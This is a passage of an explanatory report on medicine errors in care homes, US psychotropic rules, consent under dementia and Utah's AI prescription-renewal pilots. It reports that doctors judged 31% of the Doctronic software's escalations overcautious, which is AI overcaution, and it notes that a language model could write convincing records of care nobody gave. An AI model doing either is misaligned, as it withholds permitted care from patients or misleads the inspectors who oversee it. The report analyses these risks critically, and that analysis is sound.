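Many of the most harmful drugs are therefore ones that patients need, and these are often missing from lists of inappropriate medicines. The invented patient shouldn't stop furosemide or apixaban just because they are risky. She needs someone to check her weight, blood pressure, kidney function and blood count, and to change a dose in time. A reviewer who only accepts or refuses proposals to stop drugs will miss much of that work.

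## Giving and monitoring medicines in care homes

Once the GP has signed an order for lorazepam, other people have to obtain the tablets, give them and watch for their effects on the patient. Researchers who followed medicines through English care homes found errors at every stage, so things can go wrong even when the order was well chosen. Staff who give the tablets can also carry out a badly chosen order without questioning it, because they may not know that software proposed it.

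### From the order to the bedside

When the pharmacy supplies the tablets, someone adds the drug to the resident's *medication administration record*, the chart that staff follow when giving medicines and sign after each dose. With paper records, the pharmacy usually prints a new chart for each four-week supply, and staff copy in by hand any changes in between. An electronic record can take the entry straight from the pharmacy's computer. This prevents copying mistakes, but it also removes a person who might have questioned a risky combination, such as lorazepam for a woman on oxycodone.

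At each medicine round a nurse, or a trained care worker in a home without nurses, identifies the resident, checks the tablets against the chart, watches her take them and signs. If she refuses or is too sleepy to swallow, they record that instead. Many homes use packs with a separate compartment for each dose. These packs save time, but many tablets look alike once they are out of their original boxes.

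Care home staff decide whether to give each dose of an as-needed medicine. If a hypothetical patient's order reads "lorazepam 0.5 mg at night when required for agitation", a care worker has to judge what counts as agitation. A usable instruction would describe how the patient shows distress, list pain, a full bladder and constipation as things to check for first, and set a maximum number of doses. It would also require staff to ring for advice, and not give a tablet, if she is drowsy or newly confused.

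After giving a medicine, care-home staff report what happened, and the GP relies on their account when deciding whether to continue it. Staff probably influence most prescribing decisions because they start most requests for medicines, according to a proposal cited in *Pilot of a Charter to Improve Management of Medicines and Oral Care*. The care worker who asked for something to settle a resident may therefore be the one who reports that it worked. Software that reads the same notes has the same problem, because it can't detect a resident's good nights if staff record only the bad ones.

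### Error rates at each stage

*Care homes' use of medicines study* (CHUMS; Barber, Alldred and colleagues, 2009) examined the medicines of 256 residents in 55 homes in West Yorkshire, Cambridgeshire and London. The residents resembled the invented patient: on average, they were 85 years old and took eight medicines. Pharmacists reviewed each resident's notes and compared the dispensed medicines with the prescriptions and charts. The researchers also watched two medicine rounds per resident. Five clinicians scored the potential harm of each error from 0 (none) to 10 (death).

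| Stage | Errors and opportunities | Error rate | Residents affected | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 153 of 1,837 | 8.3% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| Monitoring, such as blood tests | 32 of 218 | 14.7% | 10.5% | 3.7 |
| Dispensing | 187 of 1,915 | 9.8% | 36.7% | 2.0 |
| Giving the medicine | 116 of 1,380 | 8.4% | 22.3% | 2.1 |

In CHUMS, 69.5% of residents had at least one error. This figure combines mistakes in existing prescriptions, some of them made long before, with mistakes seen during two rounds, so it isn't a daily rate. Later papers sometimes overstate it. *Process evaluation for the Care Homes Independent Pharmacist Prescriber Study (CHIPPS)*, for example, describes 70% of residents as having an error every day.

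Most dispensing errors were labelling faults, which affected 7.3% of items, while 2.3% had the wrong contents. Almost half of the errors staff made when giving medicines were missed doses, and about a fifth were wrong doses. Missing one lorazepam tablet would do the invented patient little harm, but repeatedly missing apixaban could increase her risk of a stroke.

Monitoring errors had the highest harm scores. Diuretics such as furosemide accounted for 53.1% of them and ACE inhibitors such as ramipril for 15.6%, more than any other drugs. In nine out of ten cases, nobody had requested the test. Software that notices an overdue kidney test and requests it would address a measured problem at very little risk, which isn't true of software that proposes sedatives. However, three-quarters of the monitoring errors came from one of the three areas studied, so the 14.7% monitoring error rate is a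 poor estimate for England as a whole.

Errors in dispensing and giving medicines limit what better prescribing software can achieve. About 2.5% of items had a dispensing error, excluding faulty labels, and staff made an error with 8.4% of doses. If these errors are independent, even a correct prescription has about an 11% chance of going wrong by the first dose.

Error rates may be higher than CHUMS found. Barber and colleagues cite an American study in which observers found errors in 22% of doses given in nursing homes. US rules require a home's medication error rate to stay below 5%, according to *Pharmacy Services*, a set of training slides from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. A home with the English rate of 8.4% should fail this standard, but an inspector who watched 25 doses there would have about a 37% chance of seeing no more than one error, which would put the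 measured rate at 4% or lower.

Electronic records allow much longer observation. Szczepura, Wild and Nelson (2011), in *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care*, used a barcode system to record every attempt to give a medicine to 345 residents of 13 English homes over three months. The records showed when staff tried to give a drug at the wrong time, to the wrong person or after it had been discontinued, and whether they averted the error. These counts aren't directly comparable with the CHUMS rates because they include averted errors, which never reach the resident.

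Scanning a barcode also can't detect that a drug should never have been ordered. If lorazepam was inappropriately ordered for the hypothetical patient at ten o'clock, the scan will still confirm that the woman, the tablet and the time match the record.

### Where an automated change can slip through

Stopping a drug is harder than starting one. Suppose the GP accepts the best proposal for the invented patient and stops oxybutynin. The electronic record may update within minutes, but her dose packs already contain three weeks of oxybutynin, mixed with her other tablets. Someone has to identify and remove the oxybutynin or send the packs back. Barber and colleagues found that staff had trouble with changes in the middle of a four-week cycle, and that prescriptions and charts often differed, so nobody could tell which was right. A system should therefore report oxybutynin as stopped only after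 the home confirms that the tablets are gone.

A hospital ward might give a care home resident lorazepam for three nights during an infection and list it in the discharge letter without an end date. Software that imports the letter would then treat this temporary sedative as a regular medicine and propose renewing it. Barber and colleagues found that hospital letters could be unclear, late or missing from the record, and that notes took up to four months to reach a resident's new GP practice. One home in their study dealt with 14 practices. They concluded that "no one took responsibility for the whole system".

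At night there are fewer people to notice a problem and usually no GP who knows the resident. An agency worker on a first shift may not know her either, and could easily assume dementia is the cause if she is hard to rouse. One line at the top of the chart would help, such as "normally wakes to her name and asks for her daughter".

Care workers may also hesitate to question an order, particularly if they have little training in medicines. An order that software drafted and a GP signed in four seconds looks the same on the chart as one written after an examination. The record should show who checked the order, when, and whether they saw the patient. It should also mark a new sedative as new for at least the first week and give a number to ring. The home's manager needs to tell care workers in advance that holding back a doubtful dose of lorazepam and ringing that number is the right thing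 to do.

### The American limits on psychotropic drugs

The United States has unusually detailed rules on how nursing homes give and monitor medicines. The rules, in title 42, section 483.45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), apply to homes that take payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the two large public insurance programmes. They don't cover assisted-living homes, where many older Americans live.

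Every resident must be free from *unnecessary drugs*. A drug is unnecessary if any of these is true:

- The dose is too high, which includes duplicating another drug.
- The resident has taken it for too long.
- Nobody is monitoring it adequately.
- There is no adequate reason for it.
- It is causing harm that calls for a lower dose or for stopping it.

The last of these would cover oxybutynin if the drug is making the hypothetical patient confused, so the rules apply to the probable cause of her agitation as well as to the sedative.

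The regulation sets further limits on psychotropic drugs and names four groups: antipsychotics, antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and hypnotics (sleeping pills). These include lorazepam and her sertraline but not oxycodone, although it can sedate her as much as either. CMS's *Appendix PP State Operations Manual F605* (2025), the guidance that inspectors follow, extends the limits to other drugs that act on the brain when a prescriber uses them in place of psychotropics. For example, the limits cover valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, when it is given for a mental health disorder to someone with no history of seizures or migraine. They would therefore still apply if software proposed a sedating antihistamine in place of lorazepam.

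A resident who has not been taking a psychotropic drug may start one only to treat a specific condition that a clinician has diagnosed and documented. The home must then attempt *gradual dose reduction*, which means tapering the drug to find out whether the resident can manage on less or none. A home can comply by trying this in two separate quarters of the first year, at least a month apart. It may skip an attempt if the physician documents why a lower dose would probably harm the resident.

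As-needed orders for psychotropics last 14 days. A prescriber may extend an order for lorazepam by recording a reason and a specific duration. An as-needed antipsychotic order can't be extended, and the prescriber must examine the resident in person before writing a new one. CMS states that a report from staff doesn't count as an evaluation, which also rules out renewing an as-needed antipsychotic based only on a software summary. The rule for lorazepam is weaker, since a prescriber could extend the order by signing a reason that software had drafted.

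The 14-day limit in section 483.45 applies only to as-needed orders, and the software has proposed lorazepam at night. If the GP signs that as a regular nightly dose, nothing in the section ends it on day 14, and it could continue until someone tapered it or objected. Software that drafts orders should therefore put an end date on every new sedative, whether the order is regular or as-needed.

A pharmacist must review every resident's medicines each month. The review has had to include the medical record since November 2017, according to Consumer Voice's *Revised Nursing Facility Regulations* (2024), and a physician who rejects a recommended change must record why. This check is valuable but may come late. A resident who starts lorazepam the day after the pharmacist's visit could take about 30 nightly tablets before the next one, and an as-needed order could start and expire between visits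 without the pharmacist seeing it. A home would do better to ask for a review whenever a resident starts a sedative.

These limits still appear to be in force. CMS replaced its April 2025 guidance that July but made only technical changes, according to its *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025). In November 2026 it proposed cutting many rules for nursing homes, but the changes listed in *CMS Wants to Stop Making Nursing Home Buyers Tear Out Old Rooms* (Gayed, 2026) concern matters such as vaccination, infection reports and the number of residents per room, not psychotropic drugs.

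Inspection has changed more than the rules. CMS wants inspectors to start more consistently in the evening, overnight and at weekends, according to LAO's *More After-Hours Nursing Home Surveys Coming Under Updated CMS Guidance* (2026), which is sensible for a drug that staff give at ten at night. However, since 8 September 2026 homes that qualify as high-performing may get a shorter routine inspection, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS)*. Rules about monitoring also do little if no staff are free to do it, and CMS repealed its minimum staffing standards in December 2025, as Gayed also notes.

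### When sedation becomes a restraint

A *chemical restraint* is a drug that staff use to discipline a resident or make her easier to look after, and that she doesn't need for a medical symptom. CMS gives the example of a resident who resists a bath and pinches staff. Without finding out why, staff give her a drug to subdue her before the next bath.

Most cases are less obvious, and CMS has widened its definition to cover them. Washington DSHS's *Revised Long-Term Care (LTC) Surveyor Guidance* (2025), a state agency's bulletin, notes that the new guidance says more about "convenience". CMS now treats an unnecessary drug as given for convenience if it subdues the resident or reduces the effort required of staff, whether or not anyone intended that. A well-meaning care worker who gives lorazepam because it is on the chart could therefore be giving a chemical restraint. If a drug causes prolonged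 sedation and nobody deals with it, inspectors must rate the failure as actual harm or worse.

Any drug that calms a distressed woman also makes her easier to look after, so the classification depends almost entirely on whether she needed it. CMS expects the home to have tried other approaches first, or to have documented why they would be clinically unsuitable. It also expects staff to have ruled out treatable causes of the behaviour, including pain, infection, abnormal salt levels in the blood, severe constipation and the side effects of other medicines, any of which the invented patient could have.

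The symptom-driven protocol described earlier would satisfy only part of this, because it checked for non-drug measures but not for a physical cause. A diagnosis of dementia wouldn't be enough either, because CMS doesn't accept a diagnosis alone as a reason for a psychotropic. A drug that was justified at first can also become a restraint later. If the lorazepam continues after her constipation has cleared and she is calm without it, the original reason for prescribing it no longer applies.

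Inspectors depend heavily on documents, which is a weakness of the whole approach. CMS knows of residents with a diagnosis of schizophrenia that their records don't support, and it tells inspectors to consider referring prescribers who show a pattern of such diagnoses. Software could make the problem worse. If it blocks an order until someone enters a diagnosis, busy staff have a reason to enter one, and a language model can write a convincing paragraph about non-drug measures that nobody tried. Inspectors can also interview staff and watch the resident, and this evidence is harder to fake. When a resident has dementia and takes any psychotropic, CMS's *Unnecessary Medications, Chemical Restraints/Psychotropic Medications, and Medication Regimen Review Critical Element Pathway* (2025) directs inspectors to a separate checklist on dementia care.

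### Consent when the patient has dementia

Dementia doesn't by itself remove a person's right to decide. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on whether the person can make a particular decision at the time it is needed. They must be able to understand the relevant facts, remember them long enough to weigh them up, and communicate a choice. A resident with dementia might be unable to compare the risks of lorazepam but still be able to refuse a bath or choose her lunch.

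If she can't decide, the prescriber decides in her best interests. This involves considering her past and present wishes, consulting her family where practicable, and looking for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose. The prescriber must also consider whether she is likely to regain capacity. This matters here because, if oxybutynin has caused delirium, a week after stopping the drug she may be able to discuss a sedative and may no longer need one.

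A resident's daughter can't automatically consent on her mother's behalf. In England, a relative can do so only with a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, or as a court-appointed deputy with that authority. The daughter's knowledge matters either way. She may recognise that her mother pulls at her clothes when she needs the toilet, or notice on an afternoon visit that she has stopped talking. Families can also press for sedation because the distress is hard to watch. The prescriber should then explain the risk of falls and look for the cause of the distress.

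American homes have a more explicit duty to inform. Before starting or increasing a psychotropic, they must tell the resident, her family or her representative about its benefits, risks and alternatives, and the resident has the right to decline it. The record must show that they did this beforehand. Justice in Aging's *New CMS Nursing Facility Guidance* interprets this as requiring informed consent, although CMS accepts evidence other than a signed form. A general permission signed at admission wouldn't meet this requirement, because nobody could have explained a drug that software proposed two years later.

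A resident's refusal still matters after treatment has started. If she spits out a tablet, staff should record that and tell the prescriber. Hiding the next one in yoghurt takes away her chance to refuse, and in England it would need a separate best-interests decision.

### The lorazepam order under both systems

England has no equivalent of the 14-day limit or the compulsory monthly pharmacist review. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the NHS, recommends that care-home residents have their medicines reviewed at least every 12 months. The Care Quality Commission inspects the homes and regularly finds their management of medicines below standard, according to *Protocol for a cluster randomised controlled trial to determine the effectiveness*, which describes the CHIPPS trial. In that trial, pharmacists who could prescribe took central responsibility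 for medicines in care homes. Such a pharmacist could stop the oxybutynin without persuading a GP, and might also fill the gap in responsibility that Barber and colleagues found.

Suppose again that a small dose of lorazepam, this time as needed, is the least bad choice for the invented patient.

| | US nursing home | English care home |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses her | The prescriber, using the home's comprehensive assessment | The prescriber, who also judges whether she can decide for herself |
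| What someone must record | The diagnosed condition, the other approaches tried, and that she or her representative knew the risks and alternatives beforehand | The reason for the drug, her capacity, the best-interests decision and whom the prescriber consulted |
| Who watches her | Nursing staff every day, a pharmacist every month | Care staff every day, a GP or pharmacist at reviews |
| When the order lapses | After 14 days, unless the prescriber extends it for a stated reason and period | On the date the prescriber sets |

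In either country, staff should use a sedation scale on the first nights. Well before the end date, they should tell the prescriber how often they gave the drug, whether she slept, and what she was like the next morning. She probably doesn't need a new order if they gave it twice in 14 days, but if they gave it every night, the prescriber should see her before extending the order, even though the American rule for lorazepam doesn't require an examination.

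On the last day of a lorazepam prescription, an electronic record should automatically remove the drug from the medicine round and prompt staff to return the remaining tablets. However, if the resident has taken it most nights for several weeks, stopping it automatically could cause withdrawal, so the system should alert the prescriber several days earlier to plan a taper. It shouldn't offer a one-click renewal, because someone in a hurry could use it to override the end date.

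## Prescribing without a clinician's check

In most of the examples so far, a GP signed the order before anyone gave the patient a tablet. Autonomous prescribing removes that signature. The best-known attempt is in Utah, where the company Doctronic has offered prescription renewals through an AI chatbot since January 2026. State law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah has a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which officials temporarily waive certain rules so that a company can test a product. In July 2026, however, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

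### A renewal from login to pharmacy

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Suppose the invented patient lived in Utah and was running out of apixaban. Her renewal would go through seven steps:

1. She opens a free account. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state.
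2. She proves her identity through an outside service such as ID.me.
3. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, it turns her away with an email address for technical support.
4. The software searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
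5. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether she has had the right blood tests.
6. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case, for example because her answers conflict. She can also ask for a doctor at any point.
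7. The renewal goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber even in the later phases, when the software decides alone.

The invented patient would need her daughter or a care worker to hold the phone and answer the questions, so the renewal would depend on what that person knew. A care worker on the day shift may not have heard about the nosebleed on Tuesday night.

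### What the software may not renew

The agreement bars controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people misuse them), new prescriptions and any change to existing treatment. Doctronic's software therefore couldn't start the invented patient on lorazepam, or renew it or her oxycodone later. Her other eight medicines are on the original list of 192.

Whether a drug is a controlled substance is a poor guide to whether it sedates older people. The list includes hydroxyzine and diphenhydramine, which are not controlled substances. Both are old antihistamines that the Beers criteria advise older people to avoid because they are strongly anticholinergic.

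The ban on changing treatment is sensible for untested software, but renewing a drug can still cause harm. The hypothetical patient should probably stop taking oxybutynin, but the software can only renew it or pass the case to a doctor. If nobody mentions her confusion, or her daughter attributes it to dementia, the software will probably renew the drug for another 90 days.

State officials have also overstated how cautious the list is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes furosemide, ramipril, spironolactone and levothyroxine, which doctors normally monitor with blood tests. The same memorandum proposes that patients have a blood test on file before Doctronic renews chlorthalidone, another diuretic on the list.

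### Three phases and a disputed number

The agreement moves the doctor's check from before the renewal to after it, and then reduces it to a sample.

| Phase | Renewals that a doctor checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives them |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first 250 as a total count of patients, while Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) describes it as a count of prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement supports the Stanford version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule.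 Each medication group now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to phase two.

The new rule is better than requiring 250 renewals in total, which could have been mostly cholesterol tablets, but it may still be too loose. The agreement's drug list has nine classes. One includes both furosemide and atorvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, and another, "Women's Health", includes both oxybutynin and the contraceptive pill. If the medication groups follow these classes, Doctronic's software could qualify to renew an 84-year-old's oxybutynin mainly by renewing contraceptives for women in their twenties.

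The company told The Philadelphia Inquirer in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. It probably had too few cases to make much progress. The software had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two groups could have reached 250. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October, and the state had to make a new decision to continue it. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in mid-November, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

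### The May and October figures

In May, Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

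These percentages have different denominators. Converting them all to shares of the total gives a clearer picture.

| Software's decision | Doctor's view | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Appropriate | 65.5% |
| Renew | More information needed | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 8.7% |

The first doctor therefore agreed with the software in about 85% of all cases. If "overcautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the drug, a program that approved every request would have agreed with the doctor in 74%. Doctronic's software did better, but a high agreement rate means little when most requests are easy.

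Doctronic prefers a figure of 97%, which counts every renewal that either of two doctors found appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second doctor reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, but not those the first had approved, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements. The coverage gives only percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

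The October figures come from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and Nonalgorithmic summarises it. Patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, and the software completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%, far below the 72% in the May data. The two percentages probably measure different things, since the 2,317 may include requests from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list.

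Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, with both doctors disagreeing with the software. The summary doesn't give the number of renewals they reviewed, so the rate is uncertain. It is more than 2% if they reviewed only the renewals that the software completed, which numbered fewer than 600, and 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. The higher rate fits the May data better, since about 3% of the recommended renewals had neither doctor's approval then. A flag doesn't mean that a patient was harmed, and in phase one a doctor could stop the renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

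Doctronic reports no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the state had also received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of. If the invented patient went to hospital with a bleed, the doctors there would have no particular reason to tell Doctronic, even if it had renewed her apixaban six weeks earlier.

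### The medical board's case and the state's reply

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical decision, because the dose may need changing, the patient may have new side effects or interactions, and the drug may no longer work. They warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years without reassessment.

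The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor approved every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also noted that the board is advisory and invited its members to look at the data.

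That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection, which is about what happens once doctors stop checking first. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told KUER that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths" (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). The American College of Physicians took a more measured position, opposing autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

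Utah started with little evidence of that kind. In its proposal, Doctronic relied on its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the software's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether an older patient should stay on a diuretic. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

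Relations have improved since then. The board now has a working group that meets with the state's AI office and comments on new proposals. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's data.

### The argument from access

The case for the pilot is that people are harmed when they run out of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

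Faster renewals could prevent only a fraction of those deaths, because people also stop taking medicines when they forget, feel unwell or can't afford them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, and he included cost in that 30%. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of it for later phases.

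The state's stronger argument is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests after barely looking at recent blood tests. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The office argues that requiring Doctronic to read a full medical record would hold it to a standard that many human prescribers don't meet.

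This comparison is fair but limited, as the office acknowledges. A pharmacist giving an emergency refill sees the customer and may remember them. The office also accepts that earlier test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It considered requiring access to medical records or a free video consultation for every renewal, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of these and record why any patient refuses both.

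The argument that automated prescribing improves access is weaker for a care-home resident, because the home already has a GP and staff who order repeat prescriptions. If she takes apixaban, a gap in her supply could still cause a stroke. A 30-day renewal with an automatic request for a GP review would prevent the gap without committing her to another 90 days on the same medicines.

### What a clean sample can prove

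Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find nothing unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe decisions is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Cases reviewed, none unsafe | Highest plausible true rate |
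|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The invented patient would need about 32 renewals a year for eight medicines on a 90-day cycle. If each renewal had an independent 1.2% chance of being unsafe, she would have a 32% chance of at least one unsafe renewal a year. At 0.3% per renewal, her yearly chance would be 9%.

The first row of the table applies to patients like her. If only 25 of the first 250 patients were over 80, finding no errors among them would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 11% in that age group. Frail people with dementia are also less likely to use a website that asks for a photograph of a pill bottle, so the sample could include hardly any of them. The state acknowledges it doesn't know how the people who choose the service differ from other patients.

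These limits assume that the reviewing doctor notices every unsafe renewal. If doctors catch only half, 250 clean reviews are compatible with a true rate of unsafe renewals of 2.4%. People often accepted wrong advice in the experiments on automation bias, so half may not be too pessimistic for a doctor working through a long list of completed renewals.

Phase three would find problems slowly because reviewers would check only 5% of renewals. If the service issued 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was unsafe, there would be 24 unsafe renewals in a year and a 29% chance that the sample included none of them. A 10% sample would reduce that chance to 8%. Reviewers could do much better with the same effort by checking every anticoagulant renewal for patients over 80 and very few renewals of hay-fever tablets.

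### Why agreement isn't safety

In the May data, the doctors used the information the software had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If that information was wrong or incomplete, the doctor and the software could agree and both be mistaken.

Suppose the invented patient's eGFR has fallen from 35 to 22 since her last prescription. Her daughter, who doesn't know this, reports no bleeding and no new illness. The software renews apixaban and furosemide, and the doctor reads the same answers and approves both, so the pilot records two agreements. A GP with the new kidney result would at least have checked whether the apixaban dose was still right and whether furosemide had dehydrated her.

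State officials told the medical board that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, according to the slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether the software behaves like a typical reviewer, but it doesn't show whether typical reviewers are right, and it is easier to pass when doctors often disagree.

A better study would give a separate group of doctors the full medical record and ask them to decide without seeing the software's answer. An even better one would compare falls, bleeds and hospital admissions between patients who renew through Doctronic and similar patients who renew through a clinic. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the pilot is far too small to detect a difference in any of these.

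### What the questions can't reveal

Surescripts records which medicines a pharmacy supplied. As the state's memorandum points out, it doesn't reliably include kidney results, blood pressure or hospital letters stopping a drug. Doctronic's chatbot asks whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, but an answer such as "yes, last month" doesn't give the potassium level. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, concluded that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

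Older people are most at risk from this because several dangerous changes cause no clear symptoms until late. The hypothetical patient could have any of the problems below even if her daughter truthfully reported nothing new.

| Medicine | What could have gone wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Furosemide | Dehydration, low sodium or potassium | Blood test, weight |
| Ramipril | High potassium, worse kidney function | Blood test |
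| Bisoprolol | Slow pulse, low blood pressure | Pulse and blood pressure readings |
| Apixaban | Slow bleeding, or too high a dose for her kidneys | Blood count, kidney test |
| Sertraline | Low sodium | Blood test |
| Omeprazole | Low magnesium after long use | Blood test |
| Oxybutynin | Confusion that looks like worsening dementia | Someone who knows her well |

The state has proposed extra checks for some of these drugs. Before each apixaban renewal, the software would ask about bruising, black stools, drugs such as ibuprofen and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days. A doctor would see the patient at about 90 days, check kidney function and review the patient twice a year after that. The software would need current laboratory results before releasing more of the drug.

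Those are good rules, and they should cover more drugs. The proposal requires a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for furosemide, ramipril or spironolactone, which can disturb salt levels and kidney function just as seriously. Diuretics were the main source of monitoring errors in Barber and colleagues' care-home study, and a renewal is a good time to check whether a test is overdue. Software without access to test dates will miss overdue tests at each 90-day renewal, whereas software connected to the laboratory could catch them more reliably than a busy GP.

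### New prescriptions and the other pilots

Utah has approved several more companies. Legion Health's software renews psychiatric medicines and escalates a case if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the software to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 decisions, which they review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's review plan names agreement as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Neither Doctronic's 91% agreement nor its more lenient figure of 97% would meet the standard set for Legion.

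Utah added three pilots in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI may only renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness provides care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's pilot goes further than any earlier prescribing pilot because its software can diagnose acne and start a treatment that no doctor has previously prescribed.

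The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows Nolla to choose only creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, for adults with mild or moderate acne. The software must block or escalate the case of anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has a known reason to avoid the drug. At first, two doctors must independently approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to move to weekly review of prescriptions already issued once doctors agree with at least 95% of decisions and the software has missed none of its compulsory exclusions across hundreds of cases. After that, doctors would check at least 10% of prescriptions a month. If a severe adverse event occurred, doctors would again have to review every prescription before it was issued.

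The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, although starting a drug is normally riskier than continuing one. The lower threshold is defensible for acne cream because the wrong cream usually causes sore skin, and the patient can stop using it. It would be reckless for a sedative such as lorazepam in an 84-year-old. No Utah pilot can prescribe lorazepam, since the state has excluded controlled substances from all of them.

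Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually operate without human review. Utah's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. The state should judge each proposal by the harm its mistakes could cause, because a good record with acne creams is very weak evidence that a system can prescribe heart drugs safely.

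### Hospital orders that skip the pharmacist

Hospitals have a more limited form of automation. In the United States, a pharmacist normally reviews a doctor's order before a nurse gives the first dose. Some hospitals let software release certain orders without that review, a practice called *autoverification*. For example, the software might release a standard dose of paracetamol in the emergency department if the patient has no recorded allergy and no duplicate order.

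Autoverification removes the pharmacist's check, but a doctor still chooses the drug, so it isn't autonomous prescribing. It saves time when a patient in pain would otherwise wait for a pharmacist, and it frees the pharmacist to review more dangerous orders. The risk depends on which drugs the hospital includes. If the invented patient arrived after a fall, it would be reasonable to release one dose of paracetamol without the check, but not lorazepam, because the pharmacist might be the first person to notice the oxycodone on her list.

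### ADVOCATE and the adjustment of heart medicines

The US government has a more ambitious project. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, has launched a programme called ADVOCATE to build AI agents that help manage cardiovascular disease, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. These agents are software that carries out a series of tasks by itself.

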